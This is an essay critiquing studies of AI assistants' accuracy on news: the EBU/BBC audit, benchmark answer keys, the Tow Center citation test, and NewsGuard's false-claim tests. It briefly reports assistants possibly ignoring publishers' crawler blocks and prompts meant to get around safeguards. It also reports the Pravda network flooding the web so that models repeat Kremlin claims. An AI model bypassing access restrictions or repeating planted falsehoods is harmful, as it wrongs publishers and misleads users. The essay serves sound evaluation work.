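The fall from 51% to 37% is probably too large to be chance. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about 6 to 22 percentage points. But for accuracy, the interval would run from about −1 to 13 points, so the assistants may have been no more accurate than before. The share of Gemini's responses with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

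The rounds also differed in ways that could bias the comparison in either direction. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second results worse. But coordinating 22 broadcasters in the second round meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, on which assistants tend to do worse. That should have made the second results better. The study presents the comparison only as a rough indication of the trend, which seems appropriate.

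### How much depended on who was marking

The methodology reports no double coding and no agreement coefficient, so there is no direct evidence of whether a second journalist would have marked the same responses the same way. The project teams' checks partly compensate for this because they would have removed many mistakenly flagged errors, but the teams had nothing to check when a journalist overlooked an error.

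Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of 1,000 responses have a significant issue. Journalists find 240 of them and wrongly flag another 70, for a rate of 31%. The project teams correctly remove all 70 false alarms, so the published rate is 24%, which is further from the true 30% than the journalists' 31%. The checks make the remaining flags more reliable, but the rate is now too low because nobody looked for the 60 responses with issues that the journalists missed.

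Journalists likely missed some errors, since they reported that checking a single response could take several hours. The project teams could have estimated how many by rechecking a random sample of the responses the journalists had passed. The teams also worked for the same broadcasters as the journalists, so if a newsroom had an unusually strict idea of "significant", its project team may well have shared it.

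The spread between broadcasters suggests that something besides the assistants affected the results. Across the 23 sets of responses, the share with a significant issue of any kind ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%. Sampling error alone can't explain this. With about 118 responses per set and a true rate of 45% for significant issues everywhere, about 22 of the 23 sets would have fallen between 36% and 54%. The choice of questions can't explain the spread either, because all the sets used the same 30.

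The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or had more trouble finding material on some broadcasters' sites. Some journalists may also have marked more strictly, and the EBU and BBC accept that this probably contributed. Each panel marked only its own set, so the data can't separate these explanations or show how much of a 67% rate is due to strict marking. The EBU and BBC say the study was not designed to compare countries or languages.

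A comparison of the German broadcaster DW with the BBC suggests that language is not the whole explanation. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that 53% of the responses to DW's questions had significant issues, and 29% had significant problems with accuracy. The BBC put its questions to the same assistants, also in English, but its rates were 37% and 25%. The 16-point gap in the overall rate is larger than chance would usually produce. However, the comparison is imperfect because about half of the BBC's responses were to its own local questions, and each broadcaster asked for its own sources.

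Having every panel mark the same 30 responses in English, as well as its own set, would show how much of the spread came from the journalists. This would add 690 ratings, or about a quarter more work. If one panel flagged 60% of its own responses and 55% of the shared ones, while the average panel flagged 45% of the shared ones, its journalists would be about 10 points stricter than average. Journalists of average strictness would then have flagged around 50% of that panel's own set. Thirty responses would measure strictness only roughly, but they could probably show whether the panels at 26% and 67% were applying very different standards. The same ratings could also be used to calculate the missing agreement coefficient.

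Some journalists may be stricter, or miss more errors, in a second language. The broadcasters could partly avoid this by exchanging responses in languages they share. ARD, ZDF and Switzerland's SRF all worked in German, and 14 of the 23 sets were in a language that at least one other panel used. If ARD and SRF marked each other's responses and still found a large difference between the two sets, the responses would be a more likely cause than the journalists or the language.

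### Publishers as judges

The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for an audience. The study's foreword cites the *Financial Times*'s loss of 25% to 30% of its search traffic and calls for public broadcasters to be easier to find. CBC/Radio-Canada, whose English and French services both supplied panels, was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement while its journalists marked ChatGPT's responses. The study discloses the lawsuit only in a discussion of why ChatGPT cited Wikipedia so often.

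Hiding the assistants' names gave some protection against bias towards a particular company, although journalists could probably have recognized some of the assistants. Gemini habitually wrote phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources", and Perplexity once listed 19 links under an answer that used three. Hiding the names did not prevent bias against assistants in general, because the journalists knew that every response came from one. A journalist who disliked them all could mark them all harshly without changing the ranking. Mixing in answers written by people would have guarded against this and supplied a human baseline.

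In the broadcasters' favour, they knew their own output well enough to catch errors such as Gemini listing SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics. The criteria also did not penalize assistants for using other publishers' material. And the study quotes many of the responses it criticizes, with the journalists' reasons, so readers can judge how serious those examples are, although the published totals don't let them do this for the whole dataset.

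### The instruction to use a broadcaster's sources

The instruction let the broadcasters see how assistants use their journalism, and the EBU and BBC say it did not appear to stop the assistants from using other sources.

However, the instruction may have caused some of the failures the study counted. The report suggests that Gemini's empty attributions could be a response to the instruction. Gemini may have responded to it by naming the broadcaster without finding anything the broadcaster had published. If so, a problem that affected over half of its responses could be much rarer in ordinary use. The instruction also gave assistants more opportunity to make false statements about a broadcaster's coverage. Perplexity told Portugal's RTP that it had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject.

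The broadcasters could have tested this by asking some of the questions both with and without the instruction. Without that comparison, the sourcing results are good evidence of how these assistants handled requests for a named publisher, but uncertain evidence of how they cited sources when no publisher was named. The instruction probably had less effect on the general accuracy results, though asking for one outlet's coverage could still have steered an assistant towards an old article.

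Lifting the blocks raises a similar problem, because the broadcasters restored them afterwards and ordinary users don't get the conditions that the study tested. Lifting them did let the study test how assistants use broadcasters' content when they can reach it. It probably also made the comparison between assistants fairer, since Suzgun and colleagues warn that questions based on BBC articles favour assistants whose makers have better access to the BBC. The effect on the results is hard to tell. Access to the original reporting should have helped the assistants, but it also gave them more text to misquote. Some search tools may also not have updated in time. Norway's NRK found that ChatGPT and Perplexity said they could not reach its content, or that it had not covered a story, and then linked to NRK.

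### The 45% headline

The full title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says this happens "45% of the time". The study doesn't support that wording, because the 45% includes sourcing problems in otherwise correct answers. A much better measure of misrepresentation is the report's finding that, among responses that referred to a participating broadcaster's content as a source, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies, including misquotation.

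The EBU study counted sourcing problems because users can't check an answer without usable sources, and a false attribution can damage a publisher that did nothing wrong. The 45% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often these journalists would have found a response seriously deficient as journalism, but not of how often a response contained false information.

According to the press release, the result holds "regardless of language or territory". This is fair if it means that every panel found serious problems, since even the lowest rate was 26%, but the problems were not equally common everywhere.

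The way the team chose the study's 30 questions limits its broad claim more than their small number does. The rates of significant issues, excluding sourcing, were 38% to 48% for the six worst questions and 9% to 18% for the six best. If the other 18 were spread evenly between those groups, the luck of which questions the team picked would add a standard error of only about two points to the overall rate on that measure. But the team did not pick the questions at random. It chose stories that most of the broadcasters had covered, which favoured major international news over the local and obscure subjects that people also ask about.

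### How the companies responded

None of the company statements in the news coverage addressed the study's methods. Reuters' *New research shows, AI assistants make widespread errors about news* (2025) says it had contacted the companies for comment, but gives only earlier statements. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce hallucinations. Perplexity claimed 93.9% accuracy on its website for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the study tested its default free search, so this figure doesn't contradict the study's results. DW quotes OpenAI's response to the BBC's first study, in which the company said it supported publishers by helping ChatGPT users find quality content through summaries, quotes and links.

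Reuters wrote that ChatGPT had named Francis as pope "several months after his death", but the response was dated 28 May 2025, just over five weeks after he died on 21 April.

### No third round so far

When the study came out, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures at an event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and there is no sign of a later round. The workload is a likely reason, since the EBU and BBC acknowledge that their method relies too heavily on human reviewers to run regularly at a large scale. It is also hard for the method to keep up with changes to the products. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the EBU and BBC published their results.

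## Questions with known answers from published news

Expert panels are slow, but an auditor can avoid most of the work by writing a question that a published article answers and marking responses against that answer. Software can do the marking, which is how Suzgun and colleagues scored 12,600 answers in six languages.

This design relies much less on the coder's judgment and more on the question writer's. The writer decides which facts matter, how to word each question and which answers to accept. A mistake in the answer key affects every assistant's mark on that question, whereas a journalist's misjudgment affects only a single response.

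### Writing the answer key

Suppose an article reports the council's estimate that about 400 people attended the reopening of a footbridge on 14 May 2026. The question "How many people attended the reopening?" could have more than one answer, because the police may have counted 250, and an assistant that gave their figure would be marked wrong. "About how many people attended the reopening on 14 May 2026, according to the council?" has one answer. The answer key should also set the accepted range in advance, for instance 380 to 420.

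*OKBench* (2025) builds tests from news articles, using a language model to write the questions. The model is instructed to include the article's date, with "as of" for a continuing situation and "on" for a single event, but not to use phrases such as "According to the article". The questions therefore appear to be about the world in general, while the answer key contains one article's version of events. When sources disagree, an answer based on a different source can be marked wrong.

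Questions written by a model also need human checks. In *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), GPT-5.1 read several articles about one event and wrote a question that required more than one of them, along with an answer. The model then answered the question again from the articles, and the team dropped the question if the two answers differed. GPT-5.1 also checked that each question followed the rules. One of the researchers reviewed the questions that passed and rejected about 15% of them.

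Deciding which questions are sound is partly a matter of opinion. An outside researcher who reviewed 100 of the same decisions rejected 19% and agreed with the first reviewer on 92%. If the first reviewer had rejected 15 of those 100, kappa would be about 0.72.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) kept only 1,713 of 8,400 candidate questions after manual checks. It was designed to find when a model's training data ends, so it needed questions about events nobody could have predicted, but some candidates asked about regularly scheduled events.

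Auditors can also ask the questions with search switched off. The models Zhang and colleagues tested this way answered 3.5% to 21.5% of the questions correctly. Many leading models correctly inferred that the CIA had struck a Venezuelan dock, apparently from the agency's history of covert operations. A correct answer to such a question is weak evidence that an assistant can find news.

### The Tow Center's citation test

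In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes the method. The researchers randomly selected ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose an excerpt from each article by hand. They gave every excerpt to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They then checked by hand whether each response had the right article, publisher and address.

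The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than their free equivalents but also more incorrect ones, mainly because they declined less often.

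These rates depend partly on how responses were labeled. A response with the right article and publisher but the wrong link counted as "partially incorrect", while one that left out the link counted as "correct but incomplete". Grok 3 produced 154 citations that led to error pages, so bad links probably explain much of its 94% rate. Bad links matter to publishers and to users checking a claim, but they don't mean that the response contained anything false about the news.

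The test measured how well the tools could find and credit an article, not how accurately they answered questions about events, so its 60% figure is not a general error rate. CJR acknowledges that the task may not reflect typical use and that repeating the queries would probably produce different responses.

The researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The task was therefore possible with an ordinary search engine, but the test can't measure how much better Google is than the assistants, because it excluded every excerpt on which Google failed.

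Some publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The researchers expected a blocked tool to decline to answer, but Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read. It may have ignored the blocks or found the text elsewhere. Permission did not guarantee correct answers. Ten of the publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct response. ChatGPT identified one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a content partnership with OpenAI.

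### Two weeks of BBC news

Suzgun and colleagues tested whether assistants could report details of the news. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the systems being tested, wrote 25 questions a day for each service in the language of the articles, 2,100 in all.

The four wrong options for each question imitated common reading mistakes, such as a nearby number, a quotation from the wrong person or a figure for only part of the group. The position of the correct option rotated. All six systems received each day's questions in parallel.

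| | All six services | US & Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| Average | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.3% |

These are impressive scores for events reported only hours earlier, but the conditions were favourable. The BBC is prominent in search results, and each question gave the date and described the event correctly. Accuracy fell sharply in a separate experiment whose questions contained false details.

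Ordinary users may not give an assistant such a strong hint that it needs to search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) cites a *Wired* test in which some assistants gave wildly inaccurate answers about the US capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

The search tool can matter as much as the model. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the researchers' search tool and 90% with OpenAI's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' tool and 40% with Anthropic's. The team did not control how many searches the companies' tools could make, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of these differences. Still, it shows why scores like those in the table apply only to particular products at a particular time.

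### The gap in Hindi

Every system did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other services. The gap remains without GPT-4o mini. Stanford HAI puts the other five systems' error rate at about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere.

Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to search. They think the systems understood the questions but often found English-language sources with different details. The best evidence is that with search off, accuracy in Hindi was near 60%, at least as good as in English. If the main problem were understanding Hindi, the systems should have done unusually badly without search too. Turning search on raised GPT-5's score by only 15 points in Hindi, compared with 31 points for US & Canada.

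The citation data is less persuasive. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of citations, compared with 2.2% for Aaj Tak, a mainly Hindi-language outlet. That difference is too small to explain many errors by itself.

The questions also differed, because BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education stories, and the systems did worse on those topics in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The six systems' poor results also aren't independent evidence, because all six answered the same 350 Hindi questions, and an unusually hard set would have lowered every score.

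The team sent all its queries from servers in the United States, which may have pushed search results towards English, so someone asking the same questions in Delhi might get better answers. The gap is probably real, but its size for users in India is uncertain.

### What the answer options contributed

On 6 April 2026 the team gave the systems one day's questions with and without the options. Average accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower without the options.

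Random guessing would account for only about three points of a score of 86.9%. If a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among five options for the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/5, which equals 86.9% when *k* is 83.6%.

The options probably also helped by showing what kind of answer the question required and letting systems rule out those that didn't fit what they had found. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models could often choose the right answer in popular multiple-choice tests from the options alone, without seeing the question.

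The marking rules also contributed to the difference. A free answer that said the system could not find the information counted as incorrect, so the 29% to 30% of free answers marked wrong include some that told the user nothing false.

Multiple-choice options can also change which wrong answer a model gives. When asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir, GPT-5 found reports of 50,000. The correct answer in the key was about 180,000. Since 50,000 was not an option, GPT-5 chose 10,000, a figure it had not found anywhere.

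The team says the systems ranked in the same order in both formats, but the scores on the study's project page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues), contradict this.

| 6 April 2026 | Free answers, range across three judges | With options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82–86% | 97% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.3–76.7% | 93.3% |
| Grok 4 | 78.7–79.3% | 92.7% |
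| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0–78.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7–66.0% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3–47.3% | 69.3% |

Claude ranked second on the multiple-choice test and fourth without answer options. The change in rank means little, because Claude led Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash by only one question out of 150 on the multiple-choice test. The larger gaps remained in both formats, with GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini well behind.

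Gemini 3 Pro's lead is harder to interpret. Its results cover only 100 questions and exclude Hindi, the language in which every system had done worst. The model was also one of the three judges that marked the free answers, including its own.

### Why the answers were wrong

Three language models classified the 1,497 errors from the main experiment into eight causes. The majority decided when they disagreed.

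| Cause | Share of errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The system found no relevant material, or not enough |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | It found a relevant source with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | It found the right information but gave the answer in an unusable form |
| Inference override | 8.2% | It put its own reasoning ahead of the evidence it had found |
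| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | It attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | It found the right source but misread it |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | It confused dates or used old information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | It lost an important qualification, such as "proposed" |

Retrieval failure and source divergence together make up 71.5%. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding the right source, because the systems usually extracted the right answer once they had found that source.

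The judges agreed much less about the causes of errors than about whether an answer was right. They marked 94.7% of the free answers unanimously, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.915, but were unanimous about the cause of only 54.5% of errors. Two of the three agreed on the cause of another 36.1%. All three gave different causes for the remaining 9.4%, and a fixed order of priority decided those cases.

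Part of the difference comes from having eight codes instead of two, but the published percentages imply a kappa of roughly 0.54 for causes, still far below 0.915.

A judge can mark an answer against a key mostly by comparing two phrases, but identifying the cause of an error requires reconstructing a search that outsiders can't fully observe. If a system cites an English page with a different number, it may have failed to find the Hindi article, or found it and relied on the English page instead.

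The combined 71.5% is probably more reliable than the separate figures for retrieval failure and source divergence, because confusing the two doesn't change the total. But it doesn't show that better search indexes would prevent most errors because, as the team acknowledges, the model helps choose the search terms and decide which pages to trust.

No person has yet checked a sample of the causes. The paper also gives two different lists of the judges that classified them. Both include Gemini 3 Pro, but one adds GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, while the other adds GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone repeating the classification would need to know which list is right.

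### When another source gives another figure

A response classed as source divergence may still be true. The team calls such responses "smart wrong" because they agree with the source the system used but not with the article behind the question. That label is fair if the question is clearly about what the article reported, but less fair if the question is about a general fact and another reliable source gives a different answer.

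The question about the share of merchant sailors who are Indian did not mention the BBC or specify a year. The answer key gave 7%, and GPT-5 lost the mark for answering 10%. The *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), which the shipping associations BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping published after the test, estimates that India supplies 311,936 of the world's 2,565,580 seafarers, or 12.2%. The question's answer options included 12%. The associations' previous report, from 2021, put India's share at 6%, according to News On AIR's *India becomes world’s second-largest supplier of seafarers* (2026).

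The key's figure of 7% was close to the associations' latest estimate at the time of the test. GPT-5's answer of 12% matches neither that estimate nor their newer one for 2026, but it is much closer to the newer one than 7% is. The question should have named the article if the auditor wanted the article's figure. If the auditor wanted the true share in February 2026, the evidence favours 12% over 7%.

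In another of the team's examples, both the response and the answer key appear to be wrong. The question was how many people watched Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show, "according to the report". The BBC article gave 125 million, which seems to be the audience for the whole game. Nielsen (2026), which measures American television audiences, gives 125.6 million for the game and 128.2 million for the show. None of the options was correct. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the 128.2 million figure but chose 135 million, partly because it matched an option.

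Grok 4 may have lost a mark for an answer that was more accurate than the key. The BBC article behind the question reported that *Dawson's Creek* averaged "about six million viewers" over its original run. Grok calculated an average of 4.95 million from Wikipedia's figures for each season and chose five million, which was the better answer if those figures are right.

Other disagreements with the answer key are plain errors. After a school shooting in Canada, a town councillor waited until after 17:00 to learn that his wife was safe. Gemini 3 Pro had no source for when he heard the news and answered 15:30, based on the length of the lockdown.

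A human reviewer could recheck the 490 source-divergence errors and separate false answers from those supported by evidence at least as good as the answer key's. Without that check, a range is more informative than a single score. Average accuracy is 88.1% if all 490 responses were wrong and 92.0% if none were. If none were wrong, accuracy would rise from 79% to about 87% in Hindi and from 90% to 93% in the other languages. The Hindi gap would shrink from about 11 points to six, so disputed answers could explain part of it but not all.

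### Who wrote the questions and who could read the BBC

Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the questions, also scored highest. It beat Grok 4 by 0.6 percentage points, or about 13 questions out of 2,100, and a small advantage from its own wording could account for that. As precautions, Suzgun and colleagues had the model write from BBC articles instead of inventing facts, rotated the position of the correct option, and gave every system the same questions.

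Rotating the answer options stops a system from benefiting if it favours a particular letter. Giving every system the same questions makes the scores comparable, but it can't remove an advantage that comes from how the questions are written. The team accepts that some advantage may remain and estimates it at no more than about one point. That could change which system came first, but it couldn't explain why GPT-5 finished about ten points behind. A future test could have several models write equal shares of the questions and check whether each does better on the questions it wrote.

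The team found and corrected four defective answer keys, including two for questions with duplicate options. Zhang and colleagues' rejection rates suggest that a full human review would find more problems. But there can't be many keys that no good source supports, because Grok 4 didn't write the questions and still matched 95% of the keys. Vague or easily guessed questions could be more common, since a system can still match their keys.

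Unequal access to the BBC is harder to correct for. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers and has threatened legal action over unauthorized use. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9% and Gemini 3 Pro in 4.1%. The other three systems almost never cited it. The Gemini figures may be too low because some of its citations were redirect links that the team's software could not trace. Grok's rate may be higher because it follows publishers' restrictions less strictly, so a company that respects the BBC's wishes could score lower as a result.

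To limit this problem, the team gave credit for a correct answer from any source. It says that three systems scored above 84% while citing the BBC in fewer than 1% of responses, but in its own results this is true only of Claude and GPT-5. The third, GPT-4o mini, scored 69%. Accepting any source also helps only if another outlet published the same detail, which is likely for a statement by Donald Trump but much less likely for an interview that appeared only on BBC Hindi.

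Using questions from several publishers with different access arrangements would show how much the ranking depends on the BBC. OpenAI's systems might do better on questions from publishers that license their work to OpenAI, although ChatGPT's result with the *San Francisco Chronicle* suggests that a licensing deal alone is not enough.

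## Tests with false claims and false premises

The same-day news questions described each event correctly, but people also ask about things that never happened. To test how assistants respond, an auditor picks claims that fact-checkers have shown to be false, writes prompts about them, and counts how many responses repeat the claim, rebut it or avoid it.

If the false claim were that a town's footbridge had collapsed, a neutral prompt would be "Did the footbridge collapse?" and a leading prompt would be "Why did the footbridge collapse?" The leading prompt is a false-premise question because it presupposes the collapse. A malicious prompt might be a request for a convincing news story about the collapse to post online.

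Every prompt in such a test concerns a falsehood, so the test measures how well an assistant resists false claims, not how often it makes errors in ordinary use. If an assistant repeated the false claim 35% of the time, but only one in 200 ordinary questions involved such a claim, these failures would add less than 0.2 percentage points to its overall error rate.

### NewsGuard's monitor

NewsGuard, a New York company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run a regular test of this kind since 2024. Its analysts keep a catalogue of provably false claims, which they find by monitoring popular news sources and known publishers of falsehoods. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, each round uses ten claims and three prompts per claim. The "innocent user" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, the "leading prompt" presents the claim as true, and the "malign actor" prompt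 is meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around safeguards.

Analysts code each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim and merely urges caution counts as misinformation.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, chatbots that used to decline questions about the news began searching the web and answering them. Non-responses fell from 31% to zero, so debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the share with a false claim rose from 26% to 35%.

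August may also have been an unusual month, since NewsGuard picks new claims for each round and some are harder than others. NewsGuard (2025) counted false claims in 94 of 330 responses (28%) that June. In July the rate was 20%, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). An anniversary comparison based on July would have shown a rise from 18% to only 20%.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives the latest published rate, just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May, but it doesn't give a rate on its public page and asks readers to fill in a form to get the report.

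In August 2025, NewsGuard also published scores for named chatbots for the first time. The Decoder lists Claude at 10%, Gemini at 17%, ChatGPT at 40% and Inflection's chatbot at 57%. Each chatbot was given only 30 prompts, so ChatGPT's true rate could have been anywhere from about 25% to 58%, and the actual range is wider because the prompts covered only ten claims. The gap between Claude and Inflection is too large to be chance, but the order of the chatbots in the middle is unreliable.

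NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it sells AI companies custom tests of their products and access to its catalogue of false claims, and high failure rates make both easier to sell. It doesn't publish the full set of prompts, although it says it has given researchers newer prompts on request.

Critics have objected that the leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some users start with false assumptions and some propagandists use chatbots. That justifies testing all three styles of prompt, but not adding their results together. Someone who asks for a fake news story isn't misled by receiving one. The assistant has failed to prevent misuse, which is a different problem from giving wrong information to someone who wants the truth.

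### The dispute over the Pravda network

In March 2025 NewsGuard used the same method to test claims from the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the real audience was probably AI models. It used the term "LLM grooming" for the network's tactic of flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models will absorb and repeat them.

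NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. That April, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a rate of only 5% (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
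|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 45: neutral, leading and malicious versions for 15 claims | 13 neutral questions |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Responses | 450 | 416, from eight runs of each question on each chatbot |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |
| Treatment of hedged answers | Misinformation if the only correction is a caveat | Supportive only if the answer confirms the claim |

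The studies' results differ much less on how often chatbots linked to the network than on how often they repeated its claims. The prompts probably explain much of the difference in how often claims were repeated. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, although Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social.

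If NewsGuard's chatbots had repeated claims in 5% of responses to neutral prompts and 48% of responses to the other two styles, the overall rate would still have been about a third. The two results could therefore both be right, but nobody can check because NewsGuard's report gives no breakdown by style. Wording may not explain the whole difference, though. In response to a neutral question, four of NewsGuard's chatbots wrongly confirmed that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

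The counting rules probably explain less of the gap. In 20 responses that linked to Pravda sites, the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested described the claim as unverified or mentioned conflicting reports. Counting all 20 as misinformation would raise the rate from 5% to about 10%, although similar answers without Pravda links could raise it further. The choice of chatbots doesn't obviously explain the gap either. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini averaged 31% in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, close to the 35% average for all ten chatbots.

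Timing could have contributed, because Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard's report weeks after it had drawn attention to them. By then, the chatbots could find more articles debunking the claims, and the companies had had time to make changes. In an informal test for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called both the Azov and Truth Social claims false.

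Alyukov and colleagues also dispute NewsGuard's explanation, attributing the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. In an appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), they show that all 34 responses with Pravda links came from five of the 13 questions. None came from the three questions about broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. Copilot gave 28 of the 34, and all its answers to three of the questions linked to Pravda. Because the 416 responses are repeated answers to the same 13 questions, they provide much less evidence for this pattern than their number suggests.

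Links to the Pravda network also can't explain most of the false answers. Of the 21 responses that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to the network. It could have taken the claims from its training data or other websites, or produced them without any particular source, and the study doesn't show which.

Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids whether or not it aims for them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such voids, but they think the network republishes too indiscriminately to be doing so. Later research supports their emphasis on reliable coverage. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich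 and others. In that work, models rejected false narratives 93% of the time if a certified fact-checker had addressed them and 76% of the time if not. However, fact-checkers may choose more prominent claims, which would be easier to reject anyway.

NewsGuard's result is good evidence that leading chatbots could be made to repeat Kremlin claims in early 2025, and that most of those that cited sources sometimes linked to the network. It doesn't show that the network caused the failures, because NewsGuard didn't test similar false claims that the network had not spread. The Harvard study is good evidence that a few popular chatbots rarely confirmed such claims when someone asked a plain question in English. Chatbots may do worse in other languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), a NewsGuard audit in seven languages, found that chatbots repeated false claims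 or gave no answer more than half of the time in Russian and Chinese.

### Chatbots and search engines

An assistant that fails a quarter of these tests might still do better than a search engine. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines, using 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each narrative and left out malicious prompts. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

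NPR's journalists asked whether each response began by challenging the claim, analyzed it accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. They coded three yeses as a debunk, three noes as a complete failure, and anything else as "muddled". The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false narratives. They failed completely in 12 of 180 responses (6.7%), which leaves roughly 18% muddled.

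In one muddled answer, Meta AI said the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had published no such claim. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Under NewsGuard's usual rule, the answer would probably count as misinformation.

A page of search results failed if every relevant link uncritically repeated the falsehood, which happened on 18 of 120 pages (15%). Chatbots did better, even though this rule was generous to search engines. One link to a useful background article was enough for a page to pass, even if the user would have had to find it among several links that repeated the falsehood.

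However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. If Yandex produced 12 of the 18 failures, the other three failed at the same 6.7% rate as the chatbots. The result therefore supports using a chatbot over the average of these four search engines, but not necessarily over Google.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the narratives for which they appeared. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed responses gave useful context and links. The rarity of the questions doesn't undermine the comparison between chatbots and search engines, because both faced the same questions.

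### News questions with a false detail

Suzgun and colleagues tested a subtler problem, in which a user asks about a real event but gets one detail wrong. Over four days, they used Gemini 3 Flash to write 100 questions based on the BBC's US and Canada news, each with one false detail. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed, "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave 53%, but that figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. The options included 53%, but the correct answer was a new sixth option, "insufficient information to answer".

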